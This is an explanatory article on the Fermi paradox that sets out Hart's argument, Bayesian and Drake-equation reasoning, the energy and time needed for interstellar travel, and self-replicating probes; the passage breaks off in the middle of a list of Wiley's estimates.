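# Would Advanced Civilisations Visit or Observe Earth? The Fermi Paradox and the Probability Arguments on Both Sides

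## What is the argument, and what counts as a visit?

The Milky Way holds about 100 billion stars and is about ten billion years old, so many scientists expect other technological civilisations to have arisen in it, some long before ours. Yet there is no generally accepted evidence that any of them has come here. This apparent conflict is called the Fermi paradox.

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch in 1950. The argument is mostly the work of the astronomer Hart (1975), who concluded in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* that we are probably the only civilisation in the Galaxy. Other writers start from the same facts and conclude that the trip is too hard, that nobody cares to make it, or that visitors could come and go without our noticing.

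In this debate, a civilisation means any beings or machines with technology at least comparable to ours. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, prefers the phrase "technologically capable entities", partly because machines could be more common than the species that first built them.

### The argument step by step

Hart gave his argument in a few sentences of prose. Spelled out, it needs six statements:

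1. Other civilisations exist, or have existed, in the Galaxy.
2. If they exist, some could travel between the stars.
3. If some could, some would, and their travels would in the end take in the Solar System.
4. If some would, they have had time to get here.
5. If they had got here, we would know.
6. We know of no such visitors.

These cannot all be true. Grant that others exist, and the "if" statements lead one after another to visitors we know about, which contradicts our knowing of none. Anyone who accepts five of the statements therefore has to reject the one that remains. Hart rejected the existence of other civilisations and kept everything else. Each rival view rejects something different:

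| Statement rejected | What must then be true | Hart's term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Others exist | We are alone in the Galaxy | His own conclusion |
| Some could travel | Others exist, but distance, energy or engineering keeps them all at home | Physical explanation |
| Some would | Others could come, but none has chosen to | Sociological explanation |
| They have had time | Others are willing, but started too recently to have arrived | Temporal explanation |
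| We would know | Others have been here, and we have missed or lost the traces | "Perhaps they have come" |
| We know of none | We already have the evidence, for instance in reports of UFOs | "UFO Hypothesis" |

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) allows a milder form of Hart's conclusion, in which other civilisations exist but are so rare that none has taken up interstellar travel on a large scale.

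Hart sorted rival explanations into physical, sociological, temporal and "they have come" groups, which he meant to cover every plausible alternative. He included the UFO Hypothesis in the last group, but remarked that it denies the fact he wanted to explain. The sociological group is the broadest, and includes the ideas that civilisations prefer contemplation to exploration or blow themselves up, as well as the zoo hypothesis, in which others know of Earth and deliberately leave it undisturbed. Hart answered the physical explanations by calculating the fuel a starship would need, the temporal ones by estimating that explorers could cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, and the sociological ones by objecting that a reason for staying at home must hold for every civilisation at every time.

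Hart required each family of explanations to account for the absence of visitors on its own, so he did not count a mechanism that keeps 90 per cent of civilisations away as an explanation. That standard is fair if there are thousands of civilisations and much less fair if there are few. Suppose three independent hurdles each stop nine civilisations in ten. About ten out of 10,000 civilisations would get past all three, but if there were only ten to begin with, almost certainly none would. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on the initial number of civilisations, which Hart had no way of knowing.

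### Where the argument came from

Fermi never published anything on the subject. We know of his remark from the three physicists who ate with him, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, whose letters appear in *Where Is Everybody?*, Jones's 1985 report for Los Alamos National Laboratory. Konopinski remembered that on the way to lunch they had talked about flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon that blamed the saucers for the disappearance of New York's rubbish bins. The magazine ran the cartoon on 20 May 1950, which puts the lunch in that summer. Teller and York both recalled that Fermi's question came unexpectedly, and that everybody at the table understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials.

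It is harder to say what Fermi meant by his question. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) argued that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never doubted that other civilisations exist. Gray relies mainly on York, who recalled Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or not worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. Gray's quotation stops just before York writes that he was "much hazier" about these remarks and that Jones should probably discount them. It also starts just after York recalls, with more confidence, that Fermi worked through the chances of earthlike planets, life, humans and lasting technology, and concluded that "we ought to have been visited long ago and many times over".

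About half of Gray's case survives this. Someone who calculates that visitors should have come many times over is assuming that civilisations are numerous, and none of the three witnesses reported that Fermi questioned their existence. It is much less clear whether he thought travel was the obstacle. Teller remembered that Fermi, probably on the same day, gave a ten per cent chance of clear evidence within a decade that a material object could move faster than light, which suggests he had not given up on fast travel. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (Ćirković 2016), a reply to Gray, calls the historical record ambiguous but adds that this hardly matters, since a misnamed problem is still a problem.

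The idea is much older than Fermi's lunch. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, traces it to a French popular science book of 1686 by Bernard le Bovier de Fontenelle, in which a marchioness objects that if the Moon had inhabitants, they would have come to us by now. Fontenelle could only answer that they might still be learning how, which is a temporal explanation in Hart's sense. Hart published his argument in 1975, and David Viewing independently published a similar one the same year. Crawford credits Viewing as the first to spell out that there was a paradox. According to Gray, the phrase "Fermi's paradox" did not appear in print until 1977, in a paper by David Stephenson that cited Hart's answer to it.

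The physicist Frank Tipler gave the argument its other standard form in a 1980 paper. He replaced Hart's colonists with self-replicating probes, machines that build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies to other stars. In the Catalan version of the paper, *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), Tipler calculated that such probes could explore the whole Galaxy in under 300 million years using the rockets of his day. They would also need a computer of about human intelligence to run them, which did not yet exist. Gray wants the argument named after Hart and Tipler, and he had a practical reason to care, because Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cut off NASA's funding for SETI, the search for signals from other civilisations, in 1981.

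Gray also argues, in Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*, that there is no paradox because extraterrestrials might exist elsewhere and still not be here. Robert Freitas had gone further in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), which calls the argument formally invalid, partly because it relies on notions such as possibility and necessity that ordinary propositional logic cannot express. This is a good objection to the slogan "they are not here; therefore they do not exist". It has less force against the six statements above, which do contradict one another. It does show that their contradiction depends on the four "if" statements, and nobody has established any of them.

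Ćirković replies that paradoxes in physics are often not logical contradictions. Olbers' paradox, the puzzle of why the night sky is dark, is a conflict between a plain observation and assumptions that once looked reasonable, and it was worth solving. This disagreement is mostly about the word "paradox". Gray's paper is more useful for its list of what Hart and Tipler assume: that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Galaxy would fill quickly, that Earth would be among the colonised worlds, and that the Galaxy would then stay full for many millions or billions of years. The last assumption is easy to overlook, but if settlements die out, a wave of them could have passed through long ago and left our neighbourhood empty today.

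### Four kinds of contact

"They are not here" can mean several things, because a civilisation could take an interest in Earth in at least four ways.

A civilisation could study Earth from its own star system with telescopes or receivers. This remote observation is not a visit, because nothing arrives, and it leaves no trace in the Solar System. Crawford points out that Earth has had an observable biosphere for billions of years, so distant astronomers could have known about life here for most of that time, and we would see no difference.

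A civilisation could send a ship or probe that arrives and then leaves or breaks down. Such a visit might have happened once, 50 million years ago, and left little or nothing to find. Gray observes that two hundred years ago people could have said "they are not here" about dinosaurs.

It could also send a machine that stays in the Solar System to watch. Such a resident probe might be small and far from Earth. Finally, it could settle the Solar System permanently, which is the only kind of contact we could hardly overlook.

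Hart's central evidence, which he named Fact A, was the statement "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He immediately added that visitors may have come in the past, as long as none stayed to settle. Fact A therefore bears directly only on settlement. (Read literally, it also excludes explorers on Earth today, but Hart's only argument for that was his remark that very few astronomers believed in the UFO Hypothesis.) Concluding from the absence of settlers that no one has ever visited requires a further assumption, that at least one civilisation able to reach Earth would have stayed. Hart made this assumption and posed it as a challenge: for Earth to be unsettled, every civilisation with the opportunity to settle it must have declined.

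The evidence against settlement covers the past as well as the present. Crawford argues that nobody can ever have taken over Earth for their own purposes, because our evolutionary history would not then be intact. That seems right for a takeover of the whole planet, but the argument is weaker against an outpost that lasted a few thousand years in the deep past. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) take seriously the possibility that Earth was once settled and that geology has since erased the traces.

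Tipler claims more than Hart does. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) starts from the statement that extraterrestrials are "not obviously present on our planet, or in our solar system". This extends the claim to resident probes, as is natural given his argument that a self-replicating machine should be in every star system. But the wider claim needs better evidence than Fact A does, because we know what is on the surface of the Earth far better than we know what is orbiting among the asteroids. In 2026, Crawford still listed a search for artefacts in the Solar System among the things astronomers should begin.

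Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also distinguish Fact A from the failure of radio and other searches to detect any distant civilisation. Ćirković prefers to treat the two as one larger puzzle, with the absence of visitors as a special case. Keeping them separate is better for the question of visits, because the evidence differs so much in quality. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite a calculation that the radio search so far is like looking for dolphins in a small pool's worth of ocean water.

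### Distances and ages

A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, nearly ten trillion kilometres. The disc of the Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, and Prantzos treats it as roughly 3,000 light-years thick. For the density of stars near the Sun, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use 0.0023 per cubic light-year, or one star for every cube seven or eight light-years on a side. Hart counted 100 stars within 20 light-years of the Sun. A civilisation could therefore cross the disc by moving from star to star, in some thirteen thousand steps of seven or eight light-years each.

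The Solar System is 4.5 billion years old. Crawford gives the average age of rocky planets in the Galaxy as about 7 billion years, so if technology takes as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, the average civilisation would be 2.5 billion years ahead of us. Ćirković uses a median of 6.4 billion years, with an uncertainty of 0.9 billion, and gets a lead of almost 2 billion. Either lead is far longer than the travel times that Hart and Tipler calculated. Both depend on the assumption, which Prantzos states as a separate premise, that our civilisation is typical, and in particular neither the first nor the most advanced. If Earth was unusually quick to produce technology, the lead shrinks or disappears.

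### From premises to probabilities

Rejecting a premise is easy. The harder question is how far the absence of known visitors should change anyone's mind, and for that the standard tool is Bayes' rule. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis against its rival before a piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is.

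Suppose someone starts with a 20 per cent probability that we are alone in the Galaxy and an 80 per cent probability that at least one other civilisation has arisen, which gives odds of 1 to 4 that we are alone. The evidence is that we know of no visitors, which is certain if we are alone. If others have arisen, suppose there is an even chance that we would still know of none. The evidence is then twice as probable if we are alone, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds move to 2 to 4, a probability of one in three.

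A second person shares the starting odds but believes that travel is easy and visitors would be conspicuous, so that if other civilisations had arisen, there would be only a 1 per cent chance of our knowing of none. This makes the likelihood ratio 100, so the odds become 100 to 4 and the probability that we are alone rises to 96 per cent. The two people reach different answers only because they disagree about the chance of seeing nobody if somebody exists. The four "if" statements in Hart's argument (could, would, had time, would know) all affect this number.

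The rule also qualifies the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Tipler quotes from the astronomer Martin Rees and disputes. If we would have had any chance of noticing visitors, then seeing none raises the probability that there are none, though possibly by very little.

The other input is how many civilisations there are to do the visiting. Here most writers begin with the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961. It gives N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, as a product of seven factors:

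N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

- R is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- f_p is the fraction of stars that have planets.
- n_e is the average number of planets suitable for life around each star that has planets.
- f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life begins.
- f_i is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- f_c is the fraction of planets with intelligent life on which a detectable technology develops.
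- L is the average number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable.

The product of all the factors except L is the rate at which detectable civilisations appear. The number in existence equals that rate times L, as long as the rate is roughly steady. Prantzos warns that L is the length of the detectable phase, which writers sometimes mistake for a civilisation's whole lifetime. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, note that only three of the seven factors can be observed, so the formula can yield almost any number, and that it ignores how far away the civilisations are.

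Estimating visits is also difficult because N counts only the civilisations detectable at one time. Crawford illustrates this with a deliberately generous case in which one civilisation appears every year and lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would then exist today, one for every hundred million stars, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away. But over the history of the Galaxy ten billion would have appeared, roughly one for every ten stars. Any of them could have sent something here before it died out, and the total doesn't depend on how long each one lasted.

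## How much energy would a trip to Earth take?

Whether any of those civilisations could have sent something here depends first on how much energy the trip takes. The physics is old and nobody in the debate disputes it, but one well-known calculation finds that a fusion-powered starship needs about nine times its own mass in fuel, and another finds that it needs more than a billion times. The results differ almost entirely because they rest on different assumptions about the trip.

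### The energy of motion

A moving ship carries kinetic energy, and someone has to supply it. For a ship of mass M at speed v,

kinetic energy = (γ − 1) × Mc², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second. Most writers who think the trip possible assume a cruising speed of about a tenth of that, or 0.1c. There γ is 1.005, so the kinetic energy is 0.005 Mc², or half a per cent of the energy the ship would yield if all its mass turned into energy.

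The table compares a few cases with humanity's current energy use, about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, and with the Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second.

| Craft and speed | Kinetic energy | Humanity uses as much in | The Sun emits as much in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kg probe at 0.1c | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J | 24 seconds | a trillionth of a second |
| 1,000-tonne ship at 0.01c | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ J | under 3 days | a hundred-millionth of a second |
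| 1,000-tonne ship at 0.1c | 4.5 × 10²⁰ J | 9 months | a millionth of a second |
| 1,000-tonne ship at 0.99c | 5.5 × 10²³ J | 900 years | a thousandth of a second |

A thousand tonnes is a little over twice the mass of the International Space Station. Sending that much to another star at 0.1c would be a colossal project for us but trivial for a civilisation that collected even a millionth of its star's light. These figures are the minimum energy for the trip, because they leave out braking, losses in the engine and, above all, the energy needed to carry the fuel.

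### Why the fuel outweighs the ship

A rocket moves by throwing material backwards. Each small portion of exhaust carries momentum one way and gives the ship the same momentum the other way. Adding up these pushes, while the rocket gets lighter, gives the rocket equation:

starting mass / final mass = e^(v/u)

Here v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and e is about 2.718. The ratio grows exponentially with v. A rocket that reaches its own exhaust speed starts out 2.7 times as heavy as it ends, and one that reaches ten times its exhaust speed starts out 22,000 times as heavy. Stopping requires the same ratio as starting. Because the ship also has to accelerate its braking fuel, the two ratios multiply, giving e^(2v/u) for a trip that ends in a stop.

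The rockets we have could not supply this much energy. James (2026), in *Could aliens ever visit Earth?*, calculates that a chemical rocket cruising at 0.1c would need fuel with more mass than the observable universe. James, an aerospace engineer, regards nuclear fusion as more practical.

Hart made the same choice in 1975 and worked out the fuel from an energy balance. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy. He assumed that a third of this energy would end up as motion of the ship, so the mass of fuel F needed to reach 0.1c follows from

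0.005 Mc² = ⅓ × 0.007 Fc²

This gives F = 2.14M, so the ship and fuel together weigh 3.14M. The ship also needs fuel to stop, which multiplies the total by 3.14 again, to 9.88M. It sets out with about nine times its own mass in fuel, which Hart called "a rather modest requirement", since hydrogen is cheap and abundant.

The result is correct, but it depends heavily on the exhaust speed. By the rocket equation, a mass ratio of 3.14 implies an exhaust speed of 0.087c. A perfect fusion engine, with all its energy in the jet, would reach about 0.12c. Because a jet's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, Hart's engine has to put about 55 per cent of the fusion energy into a directed beam of exhaust. Nobody has built a fusion engine, so there is no working example to judge this by. If the exhaust reached only 0.033c, about 10,000 kilometres a second, the starting mass would be about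 430 times the ship's.

| Exhaust speed | Starting mass at 0.01c | At 0.05c | At 0.1c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.087c (implied by Hart) | 1.3 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.040c | 1.6 | 12 | 150 |
| 0.033c | 1.8 | 21 | 430 |

*Starting mass as a multiple of the ship's own mass, for a trip that ends in a stop.*

James estimates that a fusion ship travelling at 0.1c would need 150 times its own mass in fuel, while Hart estimates nine times. If James's figure includes braking, it corresponds to an exhaust speed of about 0.04c, and the gap between the estimates comes from a difference of about a factor of two in the exhaust speed of a hypothetical engine. Even in the worst case in the table, a 1,000-tonne ship would need about 430,000 tonnes of hydrogen, which is not an absurd amount, since the largest oil tankers ever built carried roughly that load. At 0.01c, all three engines need less fuel than the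 ship weighs.

Hart's calculation also leaves out power, which may be the more serious omission. Even if his ship accelerated very gently, taking ten years to reach 0.1c, its engine would have to produce about 1.2 million watts for every kilogram of ship and fuel. A Saturn V Moon rocket produced about 15,000 watts per kilogram at lift-off, and only for minutes. Taking a century to reach 0.1c would cut the requirement tenfold, but that is still eight times what a Saturn V produced per kilogram, and the engine would have to run for a hundred years. The German radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner raised this objection in 1962, writing that nuclear reactors are far too heavy for the thrust they give.

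### The case that the cost is prohibitive

Purcell (1960), in *Radioastronomy and Communication Through Space*, made the most quoted case against travel between the stars. Purcell, a Nobel laureate in physics, asked the staff of Brookhaven National Laboratory to imagine a crew travelling to a place 12 light-years away and back, at a top speed of 0.99c. During the trip, 28 years would pass on Earth, but the crew would age only ten, because time runs slowly for fast travellers. Purcell accepted this, but objected to the fuel the trip would need.

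Close to the speed of light the rocket equation takes a different form:

starting mass / final mass = [(1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c)]^(c/2u)

Purcell assumed that a perfect fusion engine would have an exhaust speed of c/8. To reach 0.99c, a rocket with this engine would need a starting mass 1.6 billion times its final mass. He then considered the best fuel physics allows, equal parts of matter and antimatter, which annihilate into radiation that leaves the rocket at the speed of light. This lowers the ratio to 14. But the rocket must speed up and brake twice during the trip, which raises the total ratio to 14⁴, or about 40,000. A payload of 10 tons would therefore need a rocket of 400,000 tons, half of it antimatter. Leaving at a comfortable acceleration, this rocket would emit 10¹⁸ watts of gamma rays, several times the power of all the sunlight that falls on Earth. Purcell remarked that "the problem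 is to shield the earth" and called the whole idea "preposterous". He noted that sending a ten-word radio telegram over the same distance would take about a dollar's worth of electricity.

Robert Sheaffer, a sceptical writer on UFOs, discusses Purcell's lecture alongside two other papers in Bad UFOs' *Is Interstellar Travel "Preposterous"?* (2012). Von Hoerner's paper concluded that no civilisation, including ours, will travel beyond its own planetary system, however advanced it becomes. The other, a 1967 article in *Science* by the astronomer William Markowitz, started from reports of UFOs that land and take off again. To hover or land, a spacecraft must throw mass downwards with a force close to its own weight. Markowitz calculated that if nuclear energy supplied that thrust, it would sear the ground at 85,000 °C and leave as much radioactive material as an atomic bomb. Nobody had found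 such a site, so he concluded that, if the laws of physics hold, the reports did not describe alien spacecraft.

Markowitz's argument is narrower than the other two. It counts against a nuclear-powered ship landing in a field, but it doesn't address the voyage between stars. A visitor could leave the main engine in orbit and land with a gentler one, as Apollo did on the Moon.

More recent versions of the argument still emphasise speed. The astronomer Seth Shostak, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Tuning in the Epsilon Eridani Channel*, wrote that most schemes for reaching the stars need enormous energy or exotic materials that may not exist, though he added that scientists will not call them impossible. In *Aliens might exist*, Oliver (2026) calls the energy requirement "unimaginably high" and points out that a ship travelling at the speed of light would need an infinite amount. She adds that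 travellers who came here at nearly that speed and went home would find that a century or more had passed. She also doubts that Earth has anything worth the trip.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Purcell and Oliver both assume near-light speed, a crew and a return trip, and Purcell also assumes that the ship carries its fuel. Physics requires none of these assumptions, and Purcell's own equation shows how much each one adds to the energy needed.

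Without the return trip, Purcell's antimatter ratio falls from 40,000 to about 200. If the speed is also lowered to 0.1c, the ship no longer needs antimatter. With the same perfect fusion engine that needed a ratio of 1.6 billion at 0.99c, the starting mass is about five times the ship's for a one-way trip with a stop, and about 25 times for a return trip. The ratios are preposterous almost entirely because of the speed. Hart wrote that Purcell got his enormous ratios because he considered only relativistic flight. Oliver's infinite energy applies only at the speed of light itself. At 0.1c, relativity changes the result of the ordinary formula for kinetic energy by less than one per cent.

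Purcell chose 0.99c so that the journey would not last several generations, which matters to travellers with human lifespans who want to return home. Hart listed ways around this problem, including suspended animation, travellers who live for thousands of years, ships on which generations are born and die, and robots. According to IFLScience's *If Aliens Visit Earth, They Won't Be Alive*, Shostak has argued that any visitors would be machines, because organic beings would be unlikely to give up their own and their offspring's lives to such a journey. That seems right, and it weakens the argument from energy, because a machine could travel more slowly. It needs no air or food, has no family at home, and need not come back.

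Sheaffer concedes that the three papers don't rule out journeys that take thousands of years. The fuel calculation therefore doesn't support von Hoerner's claim about every civilisation, however advanced. It is still a strong argument against quick round trips by living crews in rockets, which is how people usually picture alien visitors.

A civilisation with enough energy might be able to make even the fast trip. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider ships moving so close to the speed of light that their passengers could cross the Galaxy within a lifetime. They find that a civilisation using the whole output of one star would have enough power to sustain a galaxy-wide society of such travellers. However, they measure a civilisation's capability by its power and deliberately leave its technology open, so their result does not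 show that such ships could be built.

### Leaving the engine at home

The fourth assumption, that a ship must carry its fuel, is what makes the rocket equation so restrictive. A laser at home could instead push a ship that carries only a thin reflecting sail, because light exerts pressure on whatever it strikes. A beam of power P exerts a force of 2P/c on a perfect mirror, which is less than seven newtons per billion watts, or about the weight of 700 grams on Earth. A sail therefore mainly saves mass. Accelerating the craft to 0.1c takes roughly ten times as much light energy as its final kinetic energy, but the craft doesn't have to carry that energy on board.

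Early dismissals of starflight often overlooked laser-driven sails. In 1964 the Estonian astronomer Ernst Öpik rejected starflight, quoting Purcell with approval. Centauri Dreams notes that he seems not to have known that Robert Forward and György Marx were already studying such sails.

A laser-driven sail is hard to brake because there is no laser at the destination. A probe that only flies past doesn't need to brake, and a flypast is still a visit, but a probe that is to stay needs another method. The physicist Claudius Gros, interviewed in Universe Today's *Pros and Cons of Various Methods of Interstellar Travel*, proposes a magnetic sail, a loop of current whose magnetic field drags against the thin gas between the stars. If it works, the craft needs no braking fuel.

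In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose using fixed launchers to send out very small probes. Each probe carries a self-replicating payload, like Tipler's probes. They assume the payload has a mass of 30 grams, because a one-gram acorn can already build a tree that makes more acorns. The launchers, powered by solar collectors around the Sun, do all the accelerating, and the probe carries a rocket only to stop. Launching enough probes to start settling every galaxy within reach would take about six hours of the Sun's output, or about 14 billion years of humanity's present energy use. A civilisation that captured most of its star's output could therefore do this easily, but it is far beyond our present means.

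Armstrong and Sandberg call their assumptions conservative, and in some ways they are, since they don't use magnetic sails. They admit that the fission rocket is the weakest part. To stop a 30-gram payload from half the speed of light, it needs a starting mass of about 31 tonnes, roughly a million times the payload, even if the engine extracts 90 per cent of the available energy. At 50 per cent, the same equation gives about 3,400 tonnes. But these figures are for trips to other galaxies. To cross our own galaxy at 0.1c, the same rocket would need a starting mass of less than half a kilogram, including the payload.

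### Dust and radiation

Interstellar space contains a little dust and, by Purcell's figure, about one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre. Each atom would hit a ship travelling at 0.99c as a proton with six billion electronvolts of energy. The physicist Darol Froman estimated in a 1961 talk, *The Earth as a Man-Controlled Space Ship*, that these protons would strike a fair-sized rocket as a beam of 30 million watts. This bombardment is as good a reason to avoid near-light speed as the amount of fuel required.

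The hazard also falls quickly as speed decreases. At 0.1c the protons carry about five million electronvolts, so a fraction of a millimetre of metal will stop them, and they deliver about 23 watts per square metre, a sixtieth of the strength of sunlight near Earth. Over a 43-year trip from the nearest star, though, each square metre of the front surface would take about 4 × 10²² protons, and James expects this bombardment to erode even the toughest materials. He adds that dust grains would hit a ship at 0.1c with the energy of a .22-calibre bullet. That is true of grains about six thousandths of a millimetre across. Most interstellar grains are much smaller, but a ship could well hit some of that size on a long voyage.

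Hart dismissed such dangers by pointing to the success of Apollo and Skylab. This is one of his weaker arguments, because those missions lasted three months at most and flew thousands of times more slowly than a starship would. Armstrong and Sandberg make the better suggestion of sending spares. If dust destroys nine probes in ten, launching ten times as many makes up for the losses. That works for 30-gram probes but would not protect passengers on a ship.

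James also argues that the difficulties interact. Shielding adds mass, more mass requires more fuel, and bigger tanks need a stronger structure. He compares the designer to someone shopping for a car online who keeps adding requirements until no cars are left. He concludes that no single law forbids the voyage, but hundreds of conflicting requirements might. Armstrong and Sandberg argue instead that most requirements can be met in more than one way, so the failure of one method does not rule out the voyage. Which argument holds depends on how much the sender requires. James's ship must carry passengers and a habitat and cruise at 0.1c, so it faces many more constraints than a payload of a few grams that can take ten thousand years to arrive.

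### What real projects have shown

The most serious attempt to design such a mission is Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. A 100-billion-watt laser array on the ground would push a craft weighing a few grams for about ten minutes, accelerating it to 0.2c. The craft would fly past the nearest star about two decades later. One launch would take about as much energy as humanity uses in three seconds.

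The equipment is the expensive part. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that laser power costs about $100 per watt, which would put the price of the array at ten trillion dollars. Laser power would have to fall to between one and five cents per watt, which would bring the array down to between one and five billion dollars. The sail must be about four metres wide, weigh about a gram and survive 40,000 times Earth's gravity, but engineers have so far assembled the leading material only in pieces a few millimetres across. Most of the $100 million never appeared. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose plan Milner had adopted, said his group received less than $200,000 over eight years.

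Starshot has been on hold since 2024. Benford (2026), in *Starshot is a Success, Part I*, objects to calling it a failure, because the first phase aimed only to look for fatal flaws and see whether they had credible solutions, and it did that before the pause. Cartlidge, in *New Optics for Interstellar Flight*, thinks the project looks finished, though some researchers are still working on laser-driven sails. Scientific American's account partly supports Benford, reporting that the teams found nothing technically wrong with the basic plan. The plan remains unproven, however, because nobody has built a full-sized sail or more than a tiny part of the laser. The pause is very weak evidence about other civilisations, since it shows only what one species was willing to spend less than seventy years after its first satellite.

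Automation could change that calculation. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, supposes a civilisation whose machines can mine, build and launch in space with little supervision. A 10-kilogram probe at 0.01c has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, less than three seconds of humanity's energy use, and one launch a year for 10,000 years would cover every star system within about 100 light-years. Ivliev calls the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more probe once the industry exists, "vanishing". That is true of the energy, but the calculation leaves out the industry and any way for the probe to stop.

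The energy needed could vary by a factor of millions with the mass of the payload alone. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes, the mass of a detailed 1980 design, as the upper limit for a self-replicating payload. With a fission rocket for braking, launching that payload at 0.1c would take nearly five years of humanity's energy use, while launching their 30-gram version would take about nine seconds' worth. A civilisation that could draw on one per cent of its star's light would need less than a thousandth of a second to collect enough energy for the 500-tonne payload. We don't know what a civilisation would send, how fast it would want the payload to travel, what engine it could build, or whether its energy supply would be closer to ours or to a star's.

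## How long would it take someone to reach Earth?

A single flight from the far side of the Galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than half a million years. Most writers instead imagine a series of shorter flights, in which travellers or machines reach a nearby star, build new ships there and send them on. The settlement front is the moving boundary between the stars already reached and those not yet reached. Estimates of how long this front would take to cross the Galaxy range from under a million years to longer than the Galaxy has existed.

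### The simplest front

A first estimate needs three numbers: the length of a hop d, the speed of the ship v, and the pause T before a new colony launches a ship of its own. Each hop takes d/v + T years, so

front speed = d / (d/v + T)

Hart first assumed no pauses between flights, so the front would move as fast as the ships. At 0.1c, he wrote, it would pass through most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, which corresponds to a distance of 65,000 light-years. He then assumed that each pause would last as long as a flight, which doubles the time, and used 2 million years as a round figure.

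The table gives the time to cover the same 65,000 light-years in 6,500 hops of ten light-years each.

| Ship speed | Pause of 100 years | Pause of 1,000 years | Pause of 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1c | 1.3 million years | 7 million years | 66 million years |
| 0.01c | 7 million years | 13 million years | 72 million years |
| 0.0001c | 650 million years | 660 million years | 720 million years |

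Even the slowest of these ships, at 30 kilometres a second, less than twice the speed of Voyager 1, would cross the Galaxy in a fifteenth of the Galaxy's age. Ivliev estimates that probes travelling at 0.01c would take about 10 million years to cross the full 100,000 light-years. That excludes pauses, but thousand-year pauses would only double the time. For ships at 0.1c to take ten billion years, every colony would have to wait about 1.5 million years before launching anything. The dispute about time is therefore mostly about how long the pauses last and whether the chain of colonies breaks.

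### Hart's coincidence argument

Hart used his 2 million years as a unit of time, which makes the Galaxy about 5,000 units old. If others exist but haven't had time to reach us, then the first species able and willing to travel took about 5,000 units to appear, and we followed less than one unit later. Hart called this "a quite remarkable coincidence".

If one other civilisation began travelling between stars at a random moment in the past ten billion years, the chance that it started too recently to have reached Earth is the travel time divided by ten billion years. For a travel time of two million years, that is 1 in 5,000. If ten civilisations each started at an independent random moment, the chance that all of them started too recently is about 1 in 10³⁷.

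Choosing a starting date at random from ten billion years is too strict, because planets need time to form and life needs time to evolve. If the possible starting dates cover only the last billion years, the chance for a single civilisation rises to 1 in 500. It reaches one half only if the dates fall within about 4 million years of each other, and it is hard to see what would synchronise evolution so closely on planets whose ages differ by billions of years. A slower front has a larger effect. If it needs 70 million years to cross the Galaxy, the chance rises to 7 per cent for starting dates spread over a billion years.

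In the newest model of the timing, Spahn and Teufl assign rates at which life arises, evolves, dies out and reaches a "Space Age", and calculate the probability of contact. They find that if Earth's evolutionary timeline is typical, we should expect no contact. This conflicts with Hart less than it first appears to, because the model counts life that we could detect within a certain distance, and its Space Age begins with the ability to communicate between the stars. The model is therefore a better guide to why we have heard no radio signals than to why no travellers have arrived, since travellers can cover the distance themselves.

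Hart also used his two-million-year unit to test the idea that visitors came within the last 5,000 years and left. If they came as soon as they could, they arrived within 1/400 of a unit of our own first space flights, which would be a much stranger coincidence. If they could have come long before, something must have made all of them wait.

### Machines that copy themselves

Settlers must build an economy before they can build a starship, so they have good reasons to pause between voyages. Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, proposed sending self-replicating probes instead, of which the sender would build only the first few. If every probe made two copies, 37 generations would produce enough for all 100 billion stars in the galaxy, although the probes would still need thousands of hops to reach its far side.

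Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, cites estimates of between 4 million and 300 million years for filling the Galaxy this way. Wiley also estimated how many probes should be in the Solar System now, by multiplying four quantities:

- the number of societies that have ever existed, with each colony counted separately (100,000 to 10 billion)
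- the fraction of them that launch self-replicating probes (at least a tenth)
- the number of missions each one launches (one to ten)
- the fraction of the Galaxy that each mission reaches (at least a hundredth)

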